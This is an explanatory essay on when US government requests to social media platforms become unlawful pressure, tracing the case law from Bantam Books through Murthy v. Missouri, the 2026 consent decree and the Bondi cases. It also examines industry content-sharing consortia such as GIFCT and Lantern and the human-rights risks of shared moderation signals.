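In 2020, local election officials could report false claims about voting to the Election Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), which the nonprofit Center for Internet Security ran with federal funding. The Center passed the reports to platforms with help from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. This practice, often called switchboarding, let a county clerk use one contact instead of a separate one at each company. Three former officials told CBS News (2025) that CISA curbed its talks with platforms in 2021 after accusations of censorship.

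The Center also sent these reports to the Election Integrity Partnership, a project of research groups at Stanford and the University of Washington, with Graphika and the Digital Forensic Research Lab. Its analysts logged each misleading claim as a "ticket". On October 13, 2020, for example, a civil society group reported a well-meant Facebook post that gave voters misleading advice about marks on their ballots. An analyst found people copying the text on other platforms. A more senior analyst then added Facebook and Twitter to the ticket so they could check the post against their own rules, and a manager alerted the Center for Internet Security.

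The Election Integrity Partnership's *EIP Final Report* covers 639 tickets from September 3 to November 19, 2020. The Center for Internet Security submitted 101 of them, mostly on behalf of election officials, and the project's own staff wrote most of the others. Analysts shared 363 of the 639 tickets with at least one outside organization.

| What had happened to the link | Share |
|---|---|
| No visible action | 65% |
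| Warning label added | 21% |
| Content no longer available | 13% |
| Content hidden behind a warning | 1% |

The 35% with some visible change is only an estimate of what platforms did. It includes posts that users deleted themselves, and it omits posts that platforms quietly showed to fewer people.

RealClearInvestigations (2023), which obtained data on nearly 400 tickets, argued that the project focused mainly on the political right. It also stressed that the large platforms responded to at least 75% of the tickets in which analysts tagged them, though a response meant only that the platform was looking into the ticket.

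A defense of the project in Lawfare emphasizes the 65% and says that removals were concentrated in clear violations such as phishing and fake official accounts. This probably overstates the concentration. Platforms removed those kinds of content at the highest rate, but only nine tickets concerned phishing, and about half the links with unfounded claims that officials had rejected ballots were also gone.

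Platforms evidently used their own judgment, since they left most of the links alone. The stronger objection is that nearly all the tickets concerned what Americans were telling each other about an election, since fewer than 1% had any element of foreign interference. The organizations that submitted tickets included a State Department office and the Democratic National Committee. The FBI's tips about foreign accounts raise this problem much less often.

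### What closed in 2025, and what replaced it

The FBI stopped its regular meetings with platforms in mid-2023 because of a lawsuit over alleged government pressure. In February 2025, the Justice Department memo *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025) disbanded the task force, with the stated aims of freeing resources for more urgent priorities and ending the risk of "further weaponization".

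A month later, CISA (2025) told Congress that it had paused all activities focused on election security while it reviewed them. It had also ended federal funding for EI-ISAC, although the Center for Internet Security could continue that work with other money. State and local officials would still get general help with cyberattacks. CISA has since completed the review but will not publish it, according to CyberScoop.

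That summer the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) moved many duties of its center on foreign influence to two other offices. According to Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026), ODNI argued that the old structure raised constitutional concerns about coordination with social media companies.

By May 2026 the government had a partial replacement. Two intelligence officials, Dave Mastro and James Cangialosi, now share the job of election threats executive, and The Record reports that ODNI will follow the existing 2019 framework for notifying people about foreign interference. That framework deals with individual cases. The Inspector General had noted that it did not cover the FBI's regular information sharing with social media companies, so following it does not restore what the task force did.

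In June 2026, three Democratic senators complained in their *Letter to ODNI DOJ FBI DHS and NSA re Election Security Briefings* (2026), published by Senator Warner's office, that the administration had taken "no meaningful steps" to ensure that election officials and relevant companies received timely information. The senators are political opponents of the administration, but its own announcements do not mention a replacement for the FBI's briefings for platforms.

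### What a referral can add

In October 2020, American voters received threatening messages, and a threatening video appeared online under the name of the Proud Boys, a far-right group. The FBI learned that Iranians had made the video and gave a social media company technical details that helped it find and remove the copy on its platform. The same people had hacked a state's voter website to get information about the voters they threatened. A platform could have seen the video and the account that posted it but had no obvious way to connect them with the hack or with Iran.

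Government tips can also confirm what a company already suspects. One company told the Inspector General's staff that the FBI's information matched what it was already tracking. Another called the information "credible, actionable, and specific". All four companies the staff interviewed were generally satisfied, but nobody counted how many networks the companies would have missed without the FBI.

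The benefit was uneven because the FBI had regular contact with companies around San Francisco but only occasional contact with fewer than six elsewhere. Small forums like those used in the Russian operation that spanned more than 30 platforms probably lost little when the tips stopped, since they had rarely received any.

Reports from election officials give platforms local knowledge rather than intelligence. In 2020, a rumor spread that poll workers were giving voters Sharpies to invalidate their ballots. A moderator in California can't easily tell whether a county's machines accept Sharpie ink, but a county official can. Officials can still contact each platform themselves, but that takes more time when they are busiest.

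Large platforms still have their own investigators, tips from rivals and the work of private firms. CNN (2026) reported that one such firm, Alethea, found Chinese state media accounts and pro-Iranian influencers commenting on New York's 2025 mayoral race. State media accounts are usually open about who runs them, so this finding isn't evidence that the end of FBI tips let a covert network through. Outsiders are least likely to notice the networks that platforms are most likely to miss without government intelligence, so few new cases coming to light would be weak evidence that platforms can manage without the tips.

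## When does a government request become unlawful pressure?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government, not private firms, so a social media company may delete almost any post. If the FBI reports an account and the company removes it, the user has no constitutional complaint unless the government was responsible for the removal. To decide whether it was, American courts use a fairly clear rule that officials may persuade a company but may not coerce it. Users rarely get a judge to apply the rule because they must first show which official caused which removal.

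### Persuasion and coercion

The rule comes from a dispute over paperback books. A Rhode Island commission created to protect the morals of young people sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable. In its notices, the commission thanked a wholesaler named Silverstein in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterward to ask what he had done about the listed books, and Silverstein stopped selling them.

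The commission had no power to ban a book or fine anyone, but in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled that it was running an unconstitutional system of "informal censorship." The opinion, excerpted in Oxford University Press' *American Constitutionalism*, concedes that Silverstein was "free" to ignore the notices, in the sense that refusing would have broken no law. But the trial court had found that he did not comply voluntarily, and the justices thought that few people would lightly disregard an official's veiled threat to prosecute them.

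In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously applied the same rule to a financial regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, who headed New York's Department of Financial Services, had told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be "less interested" in punishing its regulatory violations if it stopped doing business with the NRA. Under the Court's test, reprinted on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mostly by law professors, a plaintiff must plausibly describe conduct that, in context, a reasonable person could understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Vullo was free to criticize the NRA as harshly as she liked. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) explains that the case reached the justices before either side had presented evidence, so they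 assumed the NRA's account was true without deciding whether it was.

Several appeals courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by considering four factors: the official's word choice and tone, the official's regulatory authority, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The list is not exhaustive, and no single factor decides a case, though the appeals court in *Vullo* called the mention of adverse consequences perhaps the most important.

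Government requests to platforms vary in how much pressure they apply. At one end, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, forwards a county clerk's report of a false claim about voting, as it did until mid-2022. At the other end, in a hypothetical case, an attorney general announces on television that a platform must delete a group by midnight or face prosecution.

| Factor | CISA forwards a clerk's report | An attorney general's public threat |
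|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | A neutral notice with a link | A demand with a deadline |
| Power over the company | Little, since CISA does not regulate social media | The power to investigate and prosecute |
| How the company took it | As a report to check against its rules | As a threat, if it deletes a group it had previously allowed |
| Consequences mentioned | None, and CISA's messages typically ruled them out | Prosecution |

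CISA's messages typically included a promise to take no action, "favorable or unfavorable", based on what the company decided. That promise matters because a polite tone alone would not make a request harmless, as the example of the Rhode Island commission, which was also polite, shows.

Most real requests fall between these two. An FBI agent who sends a list of usernames and threatens nothing still works for an agency that can investigate the company. The German police referrals that companies follow because a binding order may come next would score low on tone and high on power. The third factor is hard to judge because the evidence comes mainly from the company. While the officials involved are in office, its executives may deny yielding to pressure, then complain of it under the next administration.

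The government can also become responsible for a private decision, even without threatening anyone, if it "significantly encourages" the decision. The appeals court in the Missouri case described below took this to mean active, meaningful control over the company's choices. It concluded that the FBI had probably both coerced and significantly encouraged platforms, while CISA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had probably significantly encouraged them without coercing them. The Supreme Court did not decide whether that standard was right, so the law is least certain for officials who work closely with a platform but never threaten it.

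### *Murthy v. Missouri*, step by step

In May 2022, Missouri and Louisiana sued dozens of federal officials and agencies over posts about COVID-19 and elections that platforms had removed or shown to fewer people. Five social media users joined the suit: three doctors who had questioned lockdowns and mandates; Jim Hoft, who owns the news site The Gateway Pundit; and Jill Hines, a health activist in Louisiana. In July 2023, a district judge barred a long list of officials from even urging platforms to remove protected speech. An appeals court narrowed the order to bar only coercion and significant encouragement. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024).

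Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion addressed only standing, the right to sue in federal court. To have standing, a person must have an injury, or face one soon, that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably remedy. The plaintiffs wanted an injunction, which controls future conduct, so past removals mattered only as evidence of what might happen next. They had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one plaintiff's speech because of an official they had sued.

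Barrett first considered the past removals. A plaintiff had to show, for each official, that the official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted the plaintiff's posts on it. The three doctors failed to show this because the officials' messages did not match the platforms and dates of the restrictions. Two of them pointed to restrictions by Twitter or LinkedIn but relied on messages between the White House and Facebook. The record contained no evidence that White House officials had ever contacted LinkedIn.

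Hoft blamed the FBI for the removal of a post about Hunter Biden, the president's son, because the FBI had warned platforms about hacked material before the 2020 election. But Twitter had removed the post under a rule against sharing intimate pictures without consent, and the account belonged to Hoft's brother. Hoft also found his site in a CISA spreadsheet of reported misinformation. That report came from the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project that logged misleading election claims in 2020, and the spreadsheet did not show whether Twitter had acted on it.

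Hines had the best case. In May 2022 Facebook restricted her account after she posted an article about heart inflammation in vaccinated teenagers. A little over a year earlier, the CDC had warned Facebook about unsupported claims of vaccine side effects. The CDC's examples did not include heart inflammation, but the subject was at least similar. But Facebook had begun reducing the reach of her pages in October 2020, before the White House contacted the company about the pandemic and before most of its exchanges with the CDC.

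Barrett next considered the platforms' own reasons to moderate. Facebook had demoted misleading claims about elections since 2016 and removed some false health claims since 2018. It announced stricter COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began writing to it. Platforms also told the White House several times that posts it had flagged broke no rules. Barrett accepted that officials had influenced at least some moderation decisions, but the lower courts had never identified which ones.

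Finally, the majority considered whether the plaintiffs were likely to be harmed in the future. By August 2022, when Hines joined the suit, the officials' messages about COVID-19 had become infrequent, and CISA had stopped forwarding reports. An injunction would have bound only the officials, so Facebook could have gone on enforcing its rules against Hines, including any it had first adopted under pressure. The majority therefore concluded that none of the plaintiffs had standing, and it did not decide whether any official had broken the law.

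### Why coordinated moderation is hard to challenge

These requirements are especially hard to meet when companies share signals. Suppose an FBI agent wrongly tells platform A that an ordinary American's account belongs to a foreign operation. A removes the account and passes the user's email address to platform B, which reviews its own records and removes the user too. To win an injunction that would protect them on B, the user would have to learn that the agent had contacted A and that A had contacted B. They would also have to show that B acted because of the government and that this was likely to happen again. B would reply that it had done its own investigation and applied its own rules.

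Independent review by each recipient is the main protection against errors in programs such as Lantern, the child-safety exchange. In court, it also breaks the causal link between the official and the removal. A user might have a stronger case against a consortium that automatically deleted every shared match, because each removal would then be a predictable result of the first warning.

Barrett noted that past injuries would matter far more in a suit for compensation. In practice, though, federal officials are nearly immune from such suits. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officers for damages over retaliation for their speech. Congress allows damages suits against state officials, which is how the NRA could sue Vullo. But in July 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune because earlier cases had not clearly established that the alleged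 conduct was unlawful.

### The dissent's answer

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought the majority had asked for the wrong kind of link. Alito focused on Hines, Facebook and the White House, and looked at the company's rules instead of individual posts. He reasoned that officials had pressed Facebook, which then changed its rules, and that those rules governed what happened to people like Hines.

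The record considerably supports this argument. In March 2021, a White House adviser told Facebook that officials were "considering our options on what to do about" misinformation on the platform. Facebook promised to remove groups and accounts that disproportionately promoted sensational claims about vaccine risks, while acknowledging that users' own stories were often true. On July 16, President Biden said that social media platforms were "killing people". Facebook staff then discussed how to repair the relationship, given the "bigger fish we have to fry" with the administration, such as a dispute with the European Union over transfers of user data. In August, Facebook tightened its COVID-19 rules.

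Alito took the legal standard from a 2019 case about adding a citizenship question to the census. The Court had let New York sue because the question would predictably discourage some households from responding, although nobody could say which ones. By that reasoning, Hines needed to show only that restrictions on people like her were a predictable effect of the pressure. Alito also thought it didn't matter that the messages had slowed by 2022, because the stricter rules were still in force and the threats had no time limit.

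The majority replied that Hines had not made these connections herself, and that some of them rested on injuries she had never claimed. For example, Alito had inferred that Facebook's August rules stopped it from recommending her other pages because it had deleted one of her groups in July, but Hines had never said so. The evidence in the census case had also shown that the question lowered the response rate, whereas Facebook was already restricting Hines before the White House became involved.

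The majority is more convincing on the facts about Hines, but the dissent is more convincing on how influence works. A government that wants less of some kind of speech has little reason to ask a platform to remove one activist's posts when it can ask for a new rule, and the majority's test is poorly suited to catching requests of the second kind. Alito warned that officials who read *Murthy* alongside *Vullo* would learn that a sophisticated enough pressure campaign might succeed where a blunt one would not.

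### The consent decree of March 2026

The case continued after *Murthy*. The district judge, Terry Doughty, allowed the plaintiffs to gather more evidence about standing. But in January 2025 President Trump took office and signed an order accusing the previous administration of censoring Americans, so the federal government was now defending conduct that its own president had condemned. Two of the doctors had to leave the case because they had joined the government, one of them, Jay Bhattacharya, as director of the National Institutes of Health.

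On March 23, 2026, the remaining parties signed a settlement. The *Consent Decree*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, binds the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA for ten years. They may not threaten a social media company with legal, regulatory or economic punishment to make it remove or suppress protected speech, and they may not unilaterally direct or veto its moderation decisions. The decree covers only the plaintiffs' own posts on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. For the two plaintiff states, this includes posts by officials and agencies in their official roles, but not posts by ordinary people in Missouri.

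The agencies may still give companies information to use as they wish. They may also call a post false, as long as they attach no threat. If a plaintiff complains of a violation, the agency has at least 15 business days to investigate and fix it. After that, the court can order the agency to retract the offending statement, but the decree gives the court no power to impose a fine.

The White House and the FBI are not among the agencies the decree binds. The decree includes a general declaration that "the Government" cannot threaten platforms in this way, but the court can enforce only the later clauses, which name the three agencies. If a White House adviser sent Facebook the March 2021 messages again, the plaintiffs could not use the decree to stop them.

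The winning side made much larger claims. The Missouri Attorney General's *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory* announced the end of "the biggest violation of the First Amendment in our nation's history". The Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* added that the case had uncovered more than 20,000 pages of documents showing an extensive censorship campaign. Missouri's announcement also wrongly claimed that the decree "acknowledges" that the Biden administration censored posts about COVID-19, the Hunter Biden laptop story and the 2020 election. That passage of the decree describes what the plaintiffs alleged, and under another clause the settlement is not an admission of any allegation.

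DiResta (2026) gives the critics' reading in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*. A consent decree is a contract that a judge approves, and here both sides wanted it to record the same account of events. Two of the three subjects on Missouri's list also predate the Biden administration. In DiResta's view, the decree forbids threats that the plaintiffs had never linked to the removal of their own content, while allowing the agencies to keep doing what they actually did. DiResta helped run the Election Integrity Partnership at Stanford and so is not a neutral observer, but the text of the decree supports most of this reading.

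Two courts found, at a preliminary stage, that officials had probably broken the law, although critics sometimes say that no court ever found a censorship campaign. Missouri's announcement quotes the first of these courts at length. No court has cleared the officials, but those findings no longer stand. The Supreme Court reversed the order that rested on them and observed that many of the district court's findings appeared to be clearly erroneous. For example, Doughty had written that Twitter created a streamlined process for "censorship requests" from the White House. Twitter had actually told an official about a reporting portal after the White House asked it to remove an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter.

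The government settled two similar cases that spring. The conservative outlets The Daily Wire and The Federalist, along with Texas, brought one over State Department support for companies that rate the reliability of news sites. DiResta describes the resulting decree as broader than Missouri's. Until January 2036, the decree bars the department from funding or promoting tools meant to suppress or "fact-check" Americans' protected speech, and requires staff training and yearly compliance letters. In May the Justice Department (2026) announced a settlement of *Berenson v. Biden*, in which the writer Alex Berenson alleged that officials had induced Twitter to suppress his speech.

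### *Rosado v. Bondi*: officials who claimed the credit

On the day the parties signed the Missouri decree, government lawyers filed a brief in Chicago opposing an injunction against their own officials. Kassandra Rosado had created a Facebook group called "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland", where people posted videos and information about US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The political activist Laura Loomer publicly complained about the group to Attorney General Pam Bondi and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem. *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Bondi then announced that the Justice Department had got Facebook to remove the group, and that Noem made an almost identical statement. Rosado sued in February 2026 together with the company behind Eyes Up, an app for saving and viewing videos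 of ICE activity, which Apple had removed from its App Store.

These public statements gave Rosado evidence that the plaintiffs in *Murthy* had lacked. Rosado could name the officials, the platform and the group, and the officials had said that they caused the removal. On April 17, Judge Jorge Alonso ruled that the plaintiffs were likely to win. According to the Miami Herald, Alonso wrote that the officials' statements might not be direct threats to prosecute Facebook and Apple, but that "they are intimations of a threat". The Rhode Island commission's notices to Silverstein had worked in much the same way.

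The injunction followed on May 5. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the officials and their staff may not "demand or pressure" Facebook to suppress the group or Apple to suppress the app, nor threaten either company for restoring them. This is stricter than the Missouri decree, which generally permits demands made without threats. The order does not require Facebook or Apple to restore anything, but it required the government to notify both companies within a week, so they would know that officials could not lawfully punish them for restoring the group or the app. This partly addresses the problem Barrett had raised, that an injunction against officials may not change what a platform does.

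The government moved to dismiss the case in June, and Alonso denied the motion on August 4. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database page, *Rosado v. Bondi*, lists no appeal as of October 22, 2026, well after the usual 60-day period for appealing the injunction ended. The two sides were still exchanging evidence, and the officials could appeal a final judgment.

That evidence could lead to a different conclusion. Officials have political reasons to exaggerate their influence, and Facebook may have had its own grounds for removing the group. Alonso's ruling that the plaintiffs are likely to succeed is not a final verdict. The case also offers little help to people whom officials pressure quietly. Bondi and Noem lost at this stage largely because they boasted, so future officials could avoid the same result by staying quiet. Calvert (2026), in *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy*,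 points out that if the injunction becomes permanent, Bondi and Noem will have practiced the kind of pressure that Trump's own order condemned.

### *Aaron v. Bondi*

A related case has not yet had an important ruling. Joshua Aaron created ICEBlock, an iPhone app for reporting where ICE officers are. On October 2, 2025, Bondi said that her department had "reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", and that Apple had done so. Aaron sued in Washington, DC, that December. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and Aaron's other lawyers filed an *Amended Complaint* (2026) that begins with Bondi's statement.

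The government's lawyers rely on the reasoning of *Murthy*. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*, they argue that Aaron merely assumes that criticism of the app led to its removal, and has not separated the effect of that criticism from Apple's independent reasons to moderate. This argument is weaker than it was in 2024, because Bondi described a demand followed by compliance. Aaron also has a claim that does not depend on Apple's motives. His lawyers say that four officials publicly warned him of an investigation, and that he therefore gave up plans for an Android version and changed his travel arrangements.

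Both sides finished their written arguments on the motion to dismiss in April 2026. The docket showed no decision as of November 16. Aaron's lawyers have sent the judge three notices of relevant new rulings, the first of them three days after the *Rosado* decision.

### State involvement in removals under European law

European human rights law gives governments more power over speech than American law does, and courts applying it more often examine whether governments used that power through a proper legal procedure. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression from interference by public authorities, but it allows restrictions that have a basis in law, serve a listed aim such as preventing crime, and are necessary in a democratic society. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Estonia could hold a news site liable for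 hateful reader comments that it had been slow to remove. An American official could not lawfully threaten to punish a platform for many of the same comments.

The European Court of Human Rights has been strict about procedure. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), it ruled against Turkey for blocking all of Google Sites, including an academic's unrelated website, because of one page. *Engels v. Russia* (2020) is closer to *Bantam Books*. A Russian regulator threatened to block an entire website unless its owner took down a page about tools for evading internet filters. The owner removed the page himself, but the court still treated this as interference by the state and found a violation.

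A police referral poses a harder question, because it contains no explicit threat. Europol, at least, has legal authority to send referrals, under a regulation that describes them as for a company's "voluntary consideration". The European court does not appear to have decided whether such a referral counts as interference. If referrals do count, a government would have to show that a clear law permitted the referral and that the speaker could contest it, whether or not the company felt threatened. That requirement could be harder for referral programs to meet than the American test, because users often never learn that the police were involved.

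The EU's Digital Services Act partly addresses this problem. A platform that removes a post must tell the user why, including, where relevant, whether it acted on someone's notice. With that information, Hines would have had a better chance of linking a removal to the CDC. But the rule was written for notices about illegal content, so it may not cover a police referral that cites only the platform's own terms. Even where the rule applies, the platform has to identify the sender only where strictly necessary.

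## How can platform cooperation restrict speech without government pressure?

Companies can shut someone out of much of the internet without any official asking them to. The person then has no constitutional claim against them and may have no comparable service to move to. Evelyn douek, who coined the term "content cartel", warned about this in detail in 2020, and some of what she described has since happened.

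### The argument, premise by premise

Douek begins with child abuse images, for which a shared list makes sense. Almost everyone agrees that the images are harmful in every context, the law defines them fairly well, and small companies can't easily build detection tools themselves. Some people objected early on to secret central lists, but the seriousness of the harm outweighed their objections, on the understanding that the lists would stay narrow.

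Platforms then extended the model to terrorist propaganda and from there to influence operations, and each time its supporters cited the earlier success. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Congress that the terrorism database should lead to "a much more ambitious coordinating body". By 2020 there were proposals for similar cooperation on deepfakes and hate speech. The legal scholar Danielle Citron had already described part of this process as "censorship creep", in which a tool built to suppress one kind of speech is later used against others. Douek adds that cooperation spreads too. Companies could have competed to build the best detector of terrorist propaganda, and might have defined it differently, but they chose to share a list.

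A shared list makes removals more uniform. When a large platform labels a film "glorification of terrorist acts", it formally decides only for itself, but a small company with few reviewers will tend to follow its decision. To outsiders, it then looks as if many companies independently reached the same view. Douek thinks this false consensus is harmful because disagreement between platforms helps the public notice that a rule is wrong.

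Cooperation also makes it harder to hold any one company responsible. In 2019 Twitter, Facebook and Google all removed Chinese networks that were attacking Hong Kong's protesters. Facebook said it had acted on a tip from Twitter, and Google said its removals were consistent with what the other two had found. Researchers soon noticed innocent accounts among those Twitter had removed. They could do so because only Twitter had published its data, and it therefore received most of the criticism. This gives companies little reason to publish data about their removals.

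### Has the spread happened?

Shared lists have expanded mostly in areas that already had them. GIFCT has widened its criteria well beyond the sanctioned groups it began with, and in 2023 it assessed how to broaden them further. In the extract in VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database* (2023), GIFCT cites a more diverse membership and changes in extremist activity as reasons for broadening the criteria.

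The database's most common behavior label is "glorification of terrorist acts". This supports Douek's warning fairly strongly, because she had named glorification as something each platform should judge openly and independently. But the label gives little information about what the files contain. It could cover a contested sermon or a murder that the killers filmed to boast about, and Douek accepts that sharing may be justified for footage of extreme violence.

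Lantern, the Tech Coalition's exchange, still deals only with child sexual exploitation, but what it includes under that subject has changed. The Tech Coalition's 2024 list of tags includes "minor sexualization", which need not meet the legal definition of abuse material. Another tag covers images that people share to condemn abuse. In August 2025 companies began using a tag for "sadistic online exploitation", cruel or coercive behavior with a sexual element, because such abuse is common among violent extremist groups. Signals about AI-generated or AI-altered material rose from 327 in 2024 to 5,641 in 2025. Most were links to services that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Some of these services are available in major app stores, so companies evidently disagree about whether they are acceptable.

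The rule on children's data has changed the most. At the launch in 2023, companies could share nothing about child or teenage users except hashes of abuse images. By 2025 they could also, under strict conditions, share details of minors who appeared to be the main perpetrators. Each of these changes had a good reason, as such changes usually do in douek's account.

The spread of cooperation beyond these areas, which she feared, has largely stalled. Neither GIFCT's database nor Lantern covers hate speech or political deepfakes as such. Cooperation against influence operations is still informal.

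### Do companies act alike?

Both programs leave the decision to each member, but members may not always use that discretion. In 2023 the consultancy BSR reported that most Lantern participants reviewed signals by hand but that others might act on them automatically.

Companies also disagree about how to treat some kinds of content. Some treat explicit pictures that teenagers take of themselves like any other abuse image, while others give them low priority. BSR considers these differences a problem because they make signal sharing less effective, but douek considers them healthy, at least where the right rule is open to debate, so a program can't fully satisfy both.

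The law may push companies toward uniformity. According to BSR, laws that require companies to look for abuse may make them afraid to ignore a signal, which would make a voluntary program less voluntary.

Platforms can also converge without sharing any signals. After Apple removed the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones's podcasts from iTunes, other platforms quickly followed. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly decided to ban Jones from Facebook at 3 a.m. in a hotel room, after hearing what Apple had done. Douek uses this example to show that companies find it safer to act when others do, but it also weakens the argument against formal consortia, because imitation was enough to produce the same result. Platforms sometimes diverge. When a doctored video made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, appear drunk, Facebook left it up, while YouTube took it down and won public credit. Closing every shared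 database would not end uniform removals, because platforms could still imitate each other, and it would leave fewer records to inspect.

### How one wrong signal spreads

Suppose a woman who was abused as a child runs an online support group. One company's keyword search flags her conversations, and a hurried reviewer uploads her email address to a shared database with a grooming tag. In a similar example from BSR, a company uploads every conversation containing a certain keyword, and other companies can't tell what the conversations were about.

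She has accounts on eight other services that look up the address. Three investigate and find nothing. Five accept the tag and close her accounts, telling her only that she broke their child-safety rules. She cannot know that all five decisions rest on one mistake, and she has to appeal to each company separately. If each grants 70% of justified appeals, independently of the others, her chance of recovering all five accounts is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The signal stays in the database until the first company withdraws it or its retention period ends, so a company that joins next year could find it too.

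Lantern requires both sender and recipient to review each case, which should prevent this, and companies must have a way to withdraw signals that no longer apply. If everyone followed these rules carefully, the woman would probably lose one account at most. But BSR warned that the Tech Coalition might struggle to enforce the review requirement. It also noted that some harms can't be undone, such as losing a job or being arrested.

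### The deleted videos from Syria

The Syrian Archive, a civil society organization, preserves videos as evidence of human rights abuses in Syria. By early 2020 YouTube had deleted more than 100,000 of its videos, according to Douek. A witness's film of an execution can look much like the propaganda that platforms forbid, and sometimes the perpetrators' own film is the best evidence against them.

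This is an example of one company's enforcement, and Douek does not trace the deletions to GIFCT's database. The database probably could not account for all of them, since it represented only about 79,000 distinct videos even at the end of 2025.

Sharing hashes could make a loss like this much harder to repair. If one company deletes a video, an archivist can usually post it elsewhere. If that company also adds a hash to a shared database, copies on other services will match it, and reviewers there will see them labeled as terrorist material. Since GIFCT keeps no files and companies eventually delete theirs, there may be nothing left to examine unless the archivist kept a copy.

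Errors are also harder to spot in a list of hashes than in a list of links. In April 2019 a French police unit sent the Internet Archive more than 500 links to supposed terrorist propaganda, including a page of public-domain books from Project Gutenberg and a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings. Anyone who opened those links could see the mistake, but a hash of the same recordings would not show what they were, so the error could go unnoticed until somebody uploaded a matching file.

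### What BSR found in Lantern

Before Lantern launched, the Tech Coalition commissioned BSR to assess its effects on human rights. BSR did the assessment between April and August 2023 and concluded that Lantern could fill an important gap in child protection, but that sharing information could also multiply one company's errors.

Its first concern was poor signals. Some participants told BSR that they did not yet trust the quality of what others uploaded, or that a signal lacked the context they needed to investigate. A company might not know, for example, why another had concluded that the person in a sexual image was under 18. Adding context would help, but it would also mean storing more of people's private communications. James Grimmelmann, a law professor, raised the same danger more broadly in his review of douek's essay for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work. He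 warned that platforms might come to think they need to know what their users do elsewhere on the internet, so that surveillance would spread along with moderation.

BSR also thought that small companies might rely solely on Lantern to find abuse and overlook offenses particular to their own services. Other companies might not use Lantern at all, because their lawyers had advised against it for fear of breaking privacy law.

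Governments were another risk. A database of suspected offenders is attractive to police everywhere, and BSR warned that authoritarian governments might use it to violate people's rights. Participants must refuse contributions from officials and must report, within 14 days, any government request or attempt at access.

BSR expected the errors to affect some groups more than others. Political campaigns have accused gay and transgender people of "grooming" merely for discussing their identity, so a tag with that name is open to bias. In BSR's example, an American company might ban posts about transgender health care in the name of child safety and then share signals about those posts. Image software that misjudges the ages of people of color could put innocent adults on the list. Moderators also tend to make more mistakes in languages for which companies have few staff.

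The assessment made 19 recommendations. In its published response, the Tech Coalition said it had already carried out nine and was pursuing or investigating the other ten, without specifying which were which. Readers can check some of them against later reports.

| BSR's recommendation | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Train participants and check compliance | Adopted, with yearly training and reviews |
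| Set a procedure for government requests | Adopted in 2024, with guidance for participants |
| Help small companies comply | Partly adopted, through tutorials and a resource center |
| Limit how long the database keeps personal data | Adopted as a retention policy |
| Consider other industries after a pilot | Adopted for financial firms, with a further BSR review after the pilot |
| Publish counts of unfounded signals and wrongly removed accounts | Missing from the reports for 2024 and 2025 |
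| Investigate outside audits and researcher access | The Tech Coalition promised to explore both. Lantern was still closed to researchers in the 2024 report |

The Tech Coalition has mostly adopted measures that it and its members can run themselves. The two measures that would let outsiders judge Lantern's accuracy have made the least visible progress. BSR gave the coalition little help with the last one. Instead of explaining how audits and researcher access might work, BSR's assessment has a paragraph about viewers reporting abuse on Twitch, apparently left over from another project.

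Companies removed 44,210 signals from Lantern in 2025, including 453 pieces of account information. Some signals had reached the end of their retention period, and others may have been included by mistake. The Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of each removed signal, so it can't tell how many were mistakes. Recording the reason for each removal would be an easy way to start measuring errors.

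### Why competition alone is not enough

Douek thinks keeping platforms apart and letting users leave those that moderate badly would help with some problems but not with harms that recur on every platform. When Telegram removed Islamic State accounts, they moved to an app called Riot, and when Riot removed them they moved to TamTam, which had less capacity to respond. Pinterest acted against anti-vaccine misinformation, but its users could still link to the same material on other sites.

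Keeping platforms from cooperating can also favor the largest companies. YouTube spent more than $100 million on its system for detecting copyright violations, and no start-up could do the same for terrorist propaganda. If the law demands quick removal and small companies can't share tools, they may leave the market or use cruder methods. Islamic State supporters adopted JustPaste.it, a site for posting text and pictures run by one man in Poland. He struggled to moderate material in Arabic, and one option was to remove all of it. After joining GIFCT, he could look for known propaganda instead. In this case, cooperation probably protected far more speech than it suppressed.

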